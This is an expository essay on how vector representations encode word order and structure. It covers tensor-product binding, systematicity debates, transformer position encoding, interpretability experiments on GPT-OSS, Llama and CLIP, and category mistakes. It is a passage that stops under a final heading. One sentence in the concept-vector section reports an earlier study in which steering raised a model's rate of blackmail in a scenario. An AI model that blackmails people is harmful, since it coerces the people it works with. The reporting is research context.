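Several methods compress the table to the size of a single word vector. Tony Plate's method uses circular convolution. As *Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences* (Gallant and Okaywe, 2013) describes it, this operation binds X and Y, each of length D, into a vector whose entry j is the sum of XₖYⱼ₋ₖ over all k, with subscripts wrapping around from the end to the beginning. Every cell of the full table goes into exactly one of these sums, so the result has D numbers instead of D².

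In two dimensions, binding (a, b) to (1, 0) leaves it as (a, b), and binding it to (0, 1) gives (b, a). Here (1, 0) marks the subject and (0, 1) the object, "dogs" is (2, 1), and "cats" is (1, 2). The verb adds the same vector to both sentences, so it is left out. Then "dogs chase cats" is (2, 1) + (2, 1) = (4, 2), and "cats chase dogs" is (1, 2) + (1, 2) = (2, 4).

Circular convolution is commutative, so binding "dogs" to "subject" gives the same vector as binding "subject" to "dogs". This causes no confusion in these sentences because "subject" is never a filler. But binding the two nouns directly to each other would lose their order again.

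Compression loses information, so unbinding a word gives a noisy version of it. Gallant and Okaywe describe a "cleanup" step that compares the noisy vector with every word in the vocabulary and picks the closest. Hiratani and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Optimal quadratic binding for relational reasoning in vector symbolic neural architectures*, calculated how large the noise is. For a single pair of long random vectors, the average squared error after circular convolution is 0.5, on a scale where an answer of all zeros would score 1. Their computer search for a better rule of the same general kind repeatedly reached 0.2, with a rule based on the octonions, an eight-dimensional relative of the complex numbers. When a vector has to hold many pairs, this advantage disappears and a randomly chosen rule does about as well.

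Gallant and Okaywe return to slot matrices in their own method, with entries chosen at random. They add the vectors for the words in a phrase and multiply the sum by one matrix, so "smart" and "girl" share the subject matrix, and "gray" and "elephant" share the object matrix. This distinguishes "The smart girl saw the gray elephant" from "The smart elephant saw the gray girl", but loses word order within a phrase. They note that because random matrices work, a brain could bind words without each neuron's connections being specified in advance.

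For a fixed role, taking the tensor product with the role's vector and convolving with it are both linear maps on the word's vector, so each is equivalent to multiplying the word's vector by a matrix determined by the role. The two methods differ in the size of the result and in how much the roles interfere.

### One concept, several directions

Marked words fit the linear representation hypothesis, since "dogs as subject" is a direction like any other, but they make the directions harder to interpret. To find a network's features, researchers often use dictionary learning, which looks for a set of directions such that each activity vector is a sum of only a few of them. Wattenberg and Viégas consider vectors of the form x + Ay, where x and y are each made from the same m features. Dictionary learning would probably find 2m directions in these vectors, because every feature v also appears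 as Av, a duplicate they call an "echo" feature. A list of three items would produce three versions of each feature, and a tree would produce even more.

Their example is a network that adds to each word's vector a transformed copy of the previous word's vector. Toxic content then has one direction when the current word is toxic and another when the previous word was. A detector trained on harmless words at the end of a prompt might learn only the second direction. It could predict toxic output well, but if the next word depends more on the first direction, subtracting the second from the network's activity might do little to prevent toxic output.

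Compressed tensor products could be worse for dictionary learning. Binding two sums of features can combine every feature of one with every feature of the other, so m features could produce m² directions. Some of these combinations would be too rare for it to find. Wattenberg and Viégas call their argument speculative, and whether trained language models use such codes is a separate question.

### How much fits in one vector

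A further objection applies to every method that uses vectors with a fixed number of dimensions. In *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?*, Guy Emerson points out that the number of possible sentence meanings grows exponentially with sentence length, since a speaker can keep adding relative clauses. If the vectors for these meanings must stay a certain distance apart, the length of the longest vectors has to grow exponentially too. If the vectors may be arbitrarily close, the model has to store each number ever more precisely, and small changes during training would scramble the meanings. If neither option is acceptable, a sentence vector can only be a lossy summary. Emerson finds it absurd to use the same number of dimensions for a five-word sentence and for the whole of English Wikipedia.

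The argument is correct, but the growth can be very slow. In D dimensions, the number of points that fit within a radius R while staying one unit apart grows roughly as R to the power D. Telling apart all strings of n words from a vocabulary of 50,000 therefore takes a radius that grows as 50,000 to the power n/D. With 1,000 dimensions, the radius grows by a factor of only 1.24 for 20 words and about 3 for 100, but 50,000 for 1,000 words, so there is plenty of room for a sentence but not for all of Wikipedia.

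However, this calculation assumes an ideal code, and reading words out of a vector with dot products takes more space. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove how much more in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. They suppose that a layer of d neurons stores m possible features as directions, and that at most k features are active at once. If the features can be read out nonlinearly, the layer needs only about k log(m/k) neurons. If the readout must be linear, with one fixed vector to detect each feature, about k² log m neurons are enough, and no arrangement of directions needs far fewer. Adding a threshold to each detector doesn't change this number much.

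For a sentence of marked words, k is the number of words in the sentence and m is the vocabulary size times the number of roles. Doubling the sentence's length takes about four times as many neurons with linear reading, but only about twice as many with nonlinear reading. Adding roles takes few extra neurons, because the number needed depends on m only through its logarithm. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, using ten roles raises log m by about a fifth.

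The square comes from the worst case. Two random directions in d dimensions overlap by roughly 1/√d. When someone checks for one word, each of the other words in the sum adds an error of about this size. If all these errors have the same sign, they total about k/√d, and keeping that small requires d to be much larger than k². Usually the errors partly cancel, and d only has to be much larger than k. In one of Gallant and Okaywe's examples, six random vectors of 1,000 entries, each +1 or −1, are added together. The dot product of the sum with one of the six is 1,000 plus noise that is typically about 70. A model that can tolerate rare mistakes therefore needs far fewer neurons than one that has to be right about every sentence.

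### Explaining systematicity or permitting it

Smolensky's method seems to meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. It builds the vectors for "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" from the same six vectors, two for the nouns, one for the verb and three for the roles, so any system that can build one can build the other. But Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) rejected the method in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity: Why Smolensky's Solution Doesn't Work*, and Fodor (1997) maintained this view in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*.

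The dispute is partly about what counts as a part. In the written sentence "John loves the girl", the word "John" is physically on the page, and a machine that reads the page can respond to it. In the table (3, 1, 1; 3, −1, 3), no cell or group of cells contains the vector for "dogs", (2, 1). That vector is a component only in the sense that one can write the table as a sum in which it occurs. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* distinguishes two requirements for a complex symbol, that it has other symbols as parts and that its content depends on theirs. Tensor products clearly meet the second. Fodor and McLaughlin denied that they meet the first, and argued that a component that is not physically present cannot explain what a mind does.

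Smolensky gave them some support by calling the operation that builds larger structures from smaller ones a mathematical description, "not necessarily a transformation to be carried out by a network". But the paper also shows a network that extracts a filler by multiplying the table by a role vector. If later steps depend on the result, then the fact that the subject is "dogs" affects the network's behavior, even though no group of units holds "dogs" until the extraction.

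The other part of the dispute is whether systematicity has to follow from the theory. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that a connectionist network could learn to infer P from "P and Q and R" but fail to infer it from "P and Q". Tensor products don't rule out such gaps, because nothing forces networks to use them. A network could instead learn an unrelated vector for every word in every role, and these vectors would be the primitive features that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized.

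With 50,000 words, three roles and 300 numbers per vector, storing an unrelated vector for each word in each role takes 45 million numbers. Storing one vector per word and one matrix per role takes about 15.3 million, and a new word can fill all three roles as soon as it has a vector. This second design is systematic because it uses the same word vector in every role. That explains why any network with the design is systematic, but not why a mind should have the design.

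The classical theory needs a similar assumption. Fodor and Pylyshyn derive systematicity from a rule that a sentence can consist of a noun phrase, a verb and a noun phrase, where "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases. A grammar with separate lists of subjects and objects would be just as classical, and someone who had it might understand "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence that children never go through a stage like this, but the idea of a language of thought does not rule one out.

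*Systematicity redux* states the challenge as a dilemma. Connectionism is inadequate if it can't explain systematicity, and it isn't an alternative to a language of thought if it explains systematicity by implementing one. Fodor and Pylyshyn had anticipated the reply that marked features could have an internal structure. They wrote that this would be "to give up the game", because it brings back the structure that connectionists hoped to do without. Neither side persuaded the other. *On being systematically connectionist*, written a few years after Smolensky's papers, reports that no major defender of the classical view had conceded in print that connectionists had met the challenge.

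The second half of the dilemma helps answer the objection from word order. If tensor products merely implement a language of thought, then a vector space can hold the structure of one, including who did what to whom. Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could do this. They objected to the claim that networks made such structure unnecessary, so someone who only wants vectors to represent sentences can accept everything they say about systematicity.

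## How trained language models store who did what

Role vectors and slot matrices let a sum of vectors record who chases whom, but engineers do not build them into language models. We need experiments to find out whether a model trained on ordinary text marks its words in a similar way. Several experiments from 2026 suggest that language models often do, and that some other models lose these marks when they compress a whole sentence into one vector.

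### How a transformer gets order into its sums

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a separate vector for each word or word fragment in a text and updates all of these vectors in each layer. In attention, the step that lets words affect each other, the model multiplies each word's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update "chase", it takes the dot product of the query for "chase" with the key of every word, converts these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to compute a weighted sum of the value vectors.

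This procedure doesn't use word positions. The score between "chase" and "dogs" is the same in "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs", so "chase" gets the same new vector in both. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (Cirrincione, 2026) proves more generally that if a transformer has no position signal, reordering its input only reorders its output vectors. Adding layers doesn't change this, because each layer preserves the property.

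The proof assumes that every word can attend to every other. Models that write text, such as GPT-2, have a causal mask, which lets a word attend only to itself and the words before it. The mask alone can reveal word order, but it takes two layers. In the first layer, the full stop gets the same sum of word vectors at the end of "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs". But that layer also adds information from "dogs" to the vector for "chase" in the first sentence, and from "cats" in the second, so the full stop adds up different vectors in the second layer.

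Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) found in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* that models with a causal mask but no positional encodings were competitive with standard ones. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) give one reason in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*. Neighboring words draw on almost the same set of earlier words, so their vectors are similar, and a model could in principle work out positions from these similarities. The pattern appears after a single layer, even in a network with random weights.

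Most models also have an explicit position signal. The original transformer and BERT add a position vector to each word's vector. A plain sum of the results would still lose word order, because (dogs + p₁) + (chase + p₂) + (cats + p₃) equals (cats + p₁) + (chase + p₂) + (dogs + p₃). The position vectors help because the model uses them to compute queries and keys before it combines the words, so the attention weights depend on position.

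Newer models mostly use rotary encoding, which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the word's position. Suppose each position adds 30 degrees, and a query and a key both start as (1, 0). At positions 5 and 3 they are 60 degrees apart, so their dot product is 0.5. At positions 105 and 103 it is also 0.5, because position affects the score only through the distance between the words. Different pairs rotate at different speeds, which lets the model distinguish many distances. Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, notes that models usually leave the value vectors unrotated. Rotary encoding therefore changes how much each word's value vector contributes to the sum but adds no position information to the vector itself.

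Suppose attention at a full stop gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the words one, two and three places back. With the earlier vectors dogs = (2, 1), chase = (1, 3) and cats = (1, 2), "dogs chase cats" gives (1.1, 2.2) and "cats chase dogs" gives (1.6, 1.7). Fixed position weights like these can still give different strings the same total. But each layer runs many attention operations in parallel, each with its own matrices. If one picks out the previous word, x, and another the word before that, y, the layer adds Ax + By, which is the slot-matrix formula. A transformer can therefore mark words by position before adding them, although it doesn't have to.

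The explicit position signal seems to matter mainly during training. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, trained a model with rotary encoding for 14,000 steps and then without it for 2,000. It predicted text as well as a model that kept rotary encoding throughout, and better than one that never had it. A model can get word order from the causal mask alone, but it learns to do so slowly if it has no other position signal from the start.

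After a few layers, a word's vector depends on the words before it, so the assumption that a word has the same vector in every context fails for these models.

### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

Context-dependent vectors could store word order in any number of ways. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether they use Smolensky's method. Smolensky is one of the authors. Their hypothesis is that ordinary networks arrive at sums of word-role products without anyone designing them to. If so, a network's vector for a sentence should be close to

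W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b,

where each f is the vector of a word or letter, each r is the vector of its role, and the matrix W and the vector b fit the sum into the network's own coordinates. The formula is a sum of marked words plus a constant.

The test has three steps:

1. Choose a role scheme, which is a rule that gives every item in the input a role.
2. Adjust the f's, the r's, W and b until the formula's output is as close as possible to the network's vectors.
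3. Put the formula's output in place of the network's own vector, let the rest of the network run, and count how often the whole answer is still right.

The formula could easily fail, because nothing in the design of a neural network guarantees that it holds. With left-to-right roles, for example, the formula requires the vector for the list Q M Z, minus the vector for Q S, plus the vector for V S, to equal the vector for V M Z.

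McCoy and colleagues started with small networks that worked on lists of letters. They compared five role schemes, which label the list Q M Z C as follows:

| Scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | first | second | third | fourth |
| Right to left | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last |
| Two-directional | 0 before, 3 after | 1 before, 2 after | 2 before, 1 after | 3 before, 0 after |
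| Neighbors | between start and M | between Q and Z | between M and C | between Z and end |
| Bag of words | present | present | present | present |

The networks copied lists of up to six letters, reversed them, or interleaved letters from the two ends. The networks used four designs: a simple feedforward network, a recurrent network that reads one letter at a time, a transformer, and a transformer altered so that the whole list must pass through one vector. Ten copies of each design learned each task.

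Two-directional roles worked in every case. The lowest average accuracy was 0.973, for the altered transformer on reversal, and the other 11 combinations all averaged above 0.99. The bag of words did poorly throughout. Extra parameters don't explain the result, because the neighbor scheme always did worse than the two-directional scheme even though it has 729 roles compared with 21.

McCoy and colleagues also trained networks to sort letters into alphabetical order, a task in which input order doesn't matter. The bag-of-words formula worked well for these networks. The same kinds of network thus keep input order when the task requires it and can do without it otherwise.

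### What the full stop holds

McCoy and colleagues examined the vector for the full stop because large language models don't have one vector per sentence. Each word attends only to earlier ones, so the full stop's vector is the first that can contain information from the whole sentence. They tested seven models with public weights, including GPT-2, Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

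They first trained a separate decoder to rebuild the preceding text from the full stop's vector alone. For every model and layer, it was right every time on sentences like "The spy helped the poet". For lists of three to five nouns, it was usually right more than 85% of the time. For longer sentences such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer", it usually reproduced more than half of them word for word.

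McCoy and colleagues then gave the decoder the formula's output in place of the real vector. For the short sentences, the decoder made no errors when the formula used only the roles subject, verb and object. For the longer ones, it did much better with two-directional position than with syntactic roles, which describe a word by its chain of grammatical links to the main verb. The researchers conclude that the full stop mainly stores linear order. The test favors that conclusion because the decoder needs word order to repeat a sentence word for word, but follow-up analyses also supported it.

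On the longer sentences, the decoder was more accurate with the formula's output than with the real vectors it was trained on. For GPT-OSS's middle layer, its accuracy was 0.96 with the formula and 0.71 with the real vectors. McCoy and colleagues think that the real vectors follow the formula with some noise, which the formula removes. The formula also takes the actual sentence as input, so it can restore a word that the real vector represents unclearly. The 0.96 therefore measures how well the pattern fits, and 0.71 is the better estimate of how much the model's vector preserves.

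These results show that the information is there, but not that the language model uses it, because the decoder was a new network.

### Moving an adjective inside GPT-OSS

To test whether a model uses this structure, McCoy and colleagues ran GPT-OSS on six tasks and replaced its vectors for the input at all 25 layers with vectors computed from the formula. The tasks were short arithmetic problems, syllogisms, predicting the output of Python code, turning active sentences into passive ones, changing past tense to present, and turning statements into questions. GPT-OSS was right 76% of the time on syllogisms and at least 94% on the others.

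In the best role scheme on every task, each word's vector stored that word and all the words before it, and the roles were specific to the task, such as "adjective modifying the direct object" or "second letter of the list named x". With these roles, GPT-OSS did almost as well on the formula's vectors as on its own, losing at most 2.36 percentage points. Schemes in which each vector stored only its own word did worse. Position counts also did worse, but still gave reasonably good results.

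The formula also predicts how to edit a sentence. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", one can subtract the vector for "polite" as an object's adjective and add the vector for "polite" as a subject's adjective. If the model works with these sums, it should then act as though it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". McCoy and colleagues made 31 kinds of edit and counted how often the output matched the edited input:

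| Edit | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Change a number, so that −2 + 3 × −4 gives −34 instead of −14 | 0.978 |
| Swap the positions of two numbers | 0.978 |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 0.950 |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 0.980 |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 0.958 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 0.892 |
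| Average of all 31 kinds | 0.903 |

GPT-OSS uses rotary encoding, which never adds a position vector to a word, so the role vectors that these edits change must have come from training. In an experiment on the passive and tense tasks, edits that followed sentence structure usually worked, while edits that followed only linear order usually failed.

A word's identity seems to be stored mostly in its own vector, while its role also seems to affect the vectors of later words. When McCoy and colleagues edited only the vectors of the word in question, swapping it for another word still worked almost as well, but moving it to a new role worked much less often.

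### Word-role pairs the formula never saw

The formula could pass all these tests even if the network lacked the structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded. A network might have one unrelated vector for "scientist as subject" and another for "scientist as object", and fitting could reproduce both. McCoy and colleagues therefore withheld some pairs while fitting the formula. For example, they might fit it on "scientist" as an object and other nouns as subjects, but never on "scientist" as a subject. The formula could then predict the vector for "scientist as subject" only if the network builds it from the same parts as the others.

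Without shared parts, the best strategy is to fill in the familiar pairs and guess which remaining word goes in which remaining slot. Three unfamiliar pairs can be matched in six ways, so the guess is right one time in six. The formula did much better than guessing for nearly all the networks, including all seven language models. The exceptions were the small transformers that interleaved letters, and GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

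These networks therefore mostly use the systematic design, in which a word has the same vector in every role. But the pairs were withheld only from the formula's training, and the networks themselves may have seen them. McCoy and colleagues point to earlier research in which networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. They suggest that a network may develop orderly vectors only for the combinations it has seen. In that case, training produces the systematic pattern, which may not extend to new cases, as Fodor and Pylyshyn would expect.

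Researchers also have to guess the role scheme, and a richer scheme can reproduce a simpler one, so success doesn't identify the exact roles. The method can't show whether a network uses circular convolution or one of the similar methods, because they are all special cases of the formula. It describes the vectors but not how the network computes them. The sentences followed fixed patterns with small vocabularies, and the experiments on the six tasks used only GPT-OSS.

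McCoy and colleagues take the gap between 0.903 and 1 as support for Smolensky's view that networks only approximate symbol systems. They may be right, but a slightly wrong role scheme would produce the same gap.

### Which person lives in Berlin

In longer texts, as in Fodor and Pylyshyn's example with two clauses, a mark like "object" doesn't record which verb the object belongs to. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts in which, for example, Sean comes from Phoenix but lives in Perm, and Jose was born in Austin but lives in Berlin. They gave each city two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation, numbering people and relations in the order the text introduces them. Jose is the second person and living somewhere is the second relation, so Berlin is (2, 2) and Austin is (2, 1).

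A linear formula could recover both numbers from the vector for the city's name. In the middle layers of Meta's Llama 3 8B, two to five dimensions were enough for a nearly perfect fit. Plotted in the two most informative dimensions, the cities form a grid, with a row for each person and a column for each relation.

To check that the model uses this grid, Dai and colleagues moved the vector for "Berlin" around the plane and asked the model, "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" The model's score for "Berlin" was highest when the vector lay in the cell for (2, 2) and fell smoothly as the vector moved away. Distorting the vectors along the plane made the model much less accurate, while the same distortion along a random plane had little effect. Shifting the relation number of "Perm" in the question by one pushed the model toward the answer for the next relation. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B gave similar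 results. The texts came from templates and paraphrases of them, so the grid may be less regular in ordinary prose.

A model can mark a city with a position on a grid by adding that position to the city's vector. This works because a transformer keeps a separate vector for each city, and attention can look up the one with the right mark. If the model added all four cities together, the sum would still contain the marks, but it would be impossible to tell which belonged to which city. Marks that multiply, such as role matrices, are necessary only when one vector has to hold several marked words.

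### Captions as bags of words

Some widely used models do put a whole sentence into one vector. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, turns an image into one vector and a caption into another, and measures how well they match with a dot product. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) describes the usual test, in which the model is given a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle and must score "an orange square and a blue triangle" higher than "an orange triangle and a blue square". CLIP treats the concepts in each caption as an unordered collection.

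Winoground, a harder test, pairs two images with two captions made of the same words in different orders. According to *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025), CLIP-style models do only slightly better than chance on it.

The caption's vector apparently does record which color goes with which shape. *BindCLIP* (2026) reports that this information survives in the caption's vector and the image's vector separately, and that it is lost when the model compares the two. For example, suppose two captions have the vectors (1, 1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 1, −0.5, 0), where the third number records the pairing, and the image has the vector (1, 1, 0, 0.5), where the fourth number records it. Both captions have a dot product of 2 with the image, because the captions and the image record the pairing in different positions.

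Researchers have improved CLIP by training it further, often on captions with small deliberate errors. In *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026), a retrained version gained 21.9% over CLIP on a test of word order and 14.4% on relations between objects, but only 5.8% on matching attributes to objects. *Flow-CLIP* (October 2026) describes ambiguities about which attribute goes with which object that remain after a model has matched whole sentences to images. It addresses them with a further scoring step that uses evidence from the image.

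Higher benchmark scores can also come from recognizing individual things better. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Composition Break?*, tested 15 image-text models on single facts, such as "There is a sofa in the image", and on the same facts inside a full caption. CLIP recognized 69.5% of the single facts, where guessing would get 50%, and lost 2.28% of that ability when the facts were inside a caption. CE-CLIP, a retrained version, recognized 72.6% but lost 3.72%. It scored higher than CLIP on a standard benchmark (87.0% against 81.0%) but was worse at combining facts.

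The wrong captions in this study replace one word with another, such as "sofa" with "chair", so a model that ignored word order could pass. The study measures how facts get lost when a caption contains many of them. Each kind of item became harder to tell apart mainly when captions included more items of the same kind, so extra objects interfered with objects but had little effect on attributes. Models that generate text, such as Qwen3-VL, recognized far more and lost less in full captions, but they also declined as captions grew longer.

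As of late 2026, CLIP still behaves much like a bag of words when it matches pictures to captions, and retraining only partly fixes this.

### Concepts that include other concepts

Averaging can hide structure even when the model has a separate vector for every word. Researchers often build a "concept vector" by averaging a model's activity over texts about a concept and subtracting the average over other texts. Silvère Gangloff's *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, which found that such vectors don't add up the way definitions do, also tests whether they record that one concept includes another. For example, every abelian group is a group, but not every group is abelian. (A group is a set with an operation that satisfies certain rules, and it is abelian if the operation is commutative.) "Every abelian group is a group" and its false converse contain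 the same words, as do the two sentences about dogs and cats.

The vectors reflect how closely concepts are related, so a text about one structure scores higher on the vector for a closely related structure than on the vector for a distant one. But they don't reflect which structure includes the other. A text about abelian groups should score higher on "group" than a text about groups does on "abelian group", but across 520 such pairs and four models, this held only 54–57% of the time in the layer reported, which is within the range of chance.

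Simple statistics on the words and word pairs in the texts tracked closeness at least as well as the concept vectors did. They were also better at identifying texts about a given concept, scoring 0.98 against 0.72–0.79 for the vectors, where 0.5 is chance.

The model's activity does contain the missing information. Gangloff trained a linear classifier on the activity at the end of statements like "x is an abelian group" to separate true statements from near misses, where x is a group but not an abelian one. On structures not used in training, it scored about 0.85 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.98 for one with 32 billion. The same classifier scored 0.20 when given only word counts. Gangloff also built a vector by averaging the activity at the name of the object in questions like "Is x an abelian group?". This vector separated members from non-members with scores of 0.82–0.89,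 so the concept vectors failed because of what went into the average.

The usual check on a concept vector is steering, which means adding the vector to the model's activity while it writes and looking for more of the concept in the text. Steering works well for emotions, and an earlier study used it to raise a model's rate of blackmail in one scenario from 22% to 72%. For mathematical concepts, Gangloff found an effect only within a narrow range of strengths, above which the text became incoherent. In the smaller model, steering raised the frequency of the concept's name from 0.51 to about 0.7 per 100 words in texts on a closely related subject. The name didn't appear in unrelated texts, and another model acting as judge did not find the steered text to be more about the concept.

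Gangloff attributes this to a difference between reading and writing. The direction that best makes a model write the name of a mathematical concept is almost at right angles to that concept's vector, with a typical cosine of 0.01–0.02. For emotions, the cosine is several times larger.

### Several claims under one name

Reading and writing come apart because "linear representation" names more than one thing. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims. They differ in what kind of object represents a feature, and the objection from word order applies to them differently:

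| Claim | What it says | Does word order count against it? |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | The same difference separates many pairs, such as "king" and "queen" | No, though chains of relations lose their order |
| Decoding | A fixed weighted sum of a vector's entries reveals a property | No, since "dogs is the subject" can be such a property |
| Superposition | A vector is a weighted sum of feature directions | Yes, if the features are bare words |
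| Subspace | A feature may need a plane or more, like the circle of weekdays | No |

A displacement and a reading direction can be stored in the same way, but they respond differently to rescaling. If someone doubles every number in a layer and adjusts the next layer to keep the model's output the same, a displacement has to double, while a reading direction, the weights that read off a property, has to halve. The effect of adding a reading direction to the model's activity, as if it were a displacement, therefore depends on a choice of scale that researchers often leave unstated.

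McCoy and colleagues use the word-order objection against the superposition claim. The claim can be saved by counting "dogs as subject" as a feature, and the formula that fits GPT-OSS is a sum of such features. But a list with a separate feature for each word-role pair is very long, and it leaves out that "dogs as subject" and "dogs as object" come from the same vector. That shared origin let the formula predict pairs that weren't used to fit it.

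Lee and colleagues object that the hypothesis, as usually stated, can't be disproved, because a defender can respond to any nonlinear feature by saying the claim covered only some features. They propose that every claim should name a model, a layer, a feature and a set of inputs. The choice of feature can change the result. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers were only 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white, but 99% accurate at telling whether a piece belonged to the player about to move.

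Lee and colleagues also distinguish whether a property can be read from a vector from whether the model uses it, two questions that researchers often merge. The distinction matters for the experiments on word order. Decoding a sentence from the vector of its full stop shows only that the information can be read, while moving "polite" inside GPT-OSS shows whether the model uses it. CLIP's caption vectors do record which shape is orange, but the dot product that matches them to images depends little on this information.

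## Whether every vector must correspond to a meaning

The objection from free combination starts from closure, which means that the sum of any two vectors in a space is also in the space. The vectors for the words in "chase of the" have a sum, even though the phrase means nothing. The same problem arises for word matrices and role-marked vectors, because square matrices of the same size always have a product and marked vectors always have a sum. Closure is part of the definition of a vector space, so a defender has to question the objection's other premises, that many combinations of words mean nothing and that an adequate model has no representation for them.

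### What can be wrong with a string of words

People use the word "nonsense" for several different faults, and some of these faults leave the meaning intact.

| String | Fault | Does it have a meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| "The ran this" | The words don't form a sentence | No |
| "The boys eats" | Wrong verb ending | Yes |
| "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" | A contradiction and several category mistakes | Disputed |
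| "The number two is green" | A category mistake | Disputed |
| "2 + 2 = 5" | False | Yes |

Readers understand "the boys eats", so a model of meaning should give it nearly the same vector as "the boys eat". "2 + 2 = 5" must also have a meaning, because a reader has to understand it to see that it is false. Noam Chomsky used the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" in 1957 to argue that grammar is independent of meaning.

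A category mistake applies a property to the wrong kind of thing, such as a color to a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* warns that definitions like this are too loose, because they would include "Two is odd," which gives a number a property that only other numbers have but is simply false. The entry therefore picks out category mistakes by their resemblance to clear examples. Negation helps to tell them from falsehoods, since "The number two isn't green" sounds as strange as "The number two is green," while "2 + 2 isn't 5" is true and unremarkable.

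The objection requires only that some strings of words are meaningless, and many scrambled sentences are. But if word vectors are simply added, few of these strings get a different vector from a meaningful sentence. "Dogs cats chase", for example, has the same sum as "dogs chase cats". A sum corresponds to no meaningful string only when no order of the words makes sense, as with "of the the".

Operations that preserve order answer the objection from word order but strengthen the objection from free combination. With the matrices A and B, each of the 3,628,800 orders of ten different words has a different product, and nearly all of these products belong to strings that nobody would write.

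### Is "the number two is green" meaningless?

Gilbert Ryle, the Oxford philosopher who coined the term "category mistake", held in the 1930s that sentences such as "Saturday is in bed" are meaningless. By the 1950s this was the orthodox view, though W. V. Quine dismissed it as "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". Chomsky called category mistakes grammatical but meaningless in 1957, then ungrammatical in 1965. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most linguists still seem to think that they are grammatical but meaningless.

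Ofra Magidor rejects that view in *Category mistakes are meaningful* (2009), with four arguments that include one from compositionality (the principle that the meaning of a sentence comes from the meanings of its parts) and one from synonymy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several considerations on the same side:

- "The thing I am thinking about is green" is an ordinary sentence if the speaker is thinking about a pen and a category mistake if the speaker is thinking about the number two. Whether a sentence has a meaning shouldn't depend on what the speaker has in mind, so it must be meaningful in both cases.
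- "John said that the number two is green" is a perfectly good report. "John said that rides boy the on" is not. If a report gets its meaning from its parts, the part about the number two must have one.
- Critics say that a poem is pregnant, and waiters say that the ham sandwich left without paying. On one common theory of metaphor, a listener works out what the speaker means by noticing that the literal meaning can't be what the speaker intends, which requires a literal meaning.

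Defenders of the meaninglessness view can reply that some theories of metaphor need only the meanings of the individual words, so that "pregnant" takes on a new sense before it combines with "poem". Elisabeth Camp objects that some metaphors are also literally meaningful, as when someone calls Anchorage a cold city and is talking about its people. A theory that ignores the literal meaning of the whole sentence loses useful information in such cases, and a theory that uses it only in such cases has to explain metaphor in two different ways.

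The argument from compositionality bears most directly on vector spaces. Suppose a theory of meaning assigns an object to each name and, to each predicate, a function that returns "true" or "false" for every object. "a is P" then means that the function for P returns "true" for the object a. This rule is meant for sentences like "The desk is green" and "Two is prime", but it also gives a meaning to "Two is green" and "The desk is prime". Compositionality alone doesn't force this result, since it requires only that a sentence's meaning, if it has one, come from its parts. But anyone who wants to exclude category mistakes such as these has to find a rule that excludes exactly those sentences. A theory that uses no vectors therefore faces the same objection as vector addition.

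There are several positions between calling category mistakes meaningless and calling them merely false. One is that they have a meaning but are neither true nor false. Timothy Williamson argues against such truth-value gaps. He assumes that a claim that p is true if and only if p, and false if and only if not p. If the claim is neither true nor false, it follows that not p and also that not not p, which is a contradiction. Defenders of gaps have to give up one of these principles, and some philosophers would do so anyway because of the liar paradox ("This sentence is false").

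Another position is that the sentences are false, and that they sound odd because nobody could sincerely assert something so obviously false. But "2 + 2 = 5" is just as obviously false and doesn't sound odd in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a harder case for this position, the claim that London's temperature is either green or zero degrees. Its truth depends on the weather, so it isn't obviously false, but it still sounds wrong.

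Another account explains these cases better. It holds that "is green" presupposes that its subject has a color, much as "George stopped smoking" presupposes that George used to smoke. Denying a sentence leaves its presuppositions in place, which is why "The number two isn't green" is also odd. Stating the presupposition first removes the problem, so "If numbers have colors, then the number two is green" sounds better. But the account has trouble explaining why category mistakes feel different from other failed presuppositions, such as the one in "The king of France is bald".

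If category mistakes are meaningless, the vector for "the number two is green" represents no meaning. On the other accounts, it may represent a meaning, and the sentence is odd for some other reason. The oddness may also depend on the audience. "The priest is pregnant" is a category mistake among people who assume that all priests are men, but an ordinary remark among people who know women priests. A vector that depends only on the words of the sentence could not represent that difference.

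### The demand that thoughts recombine

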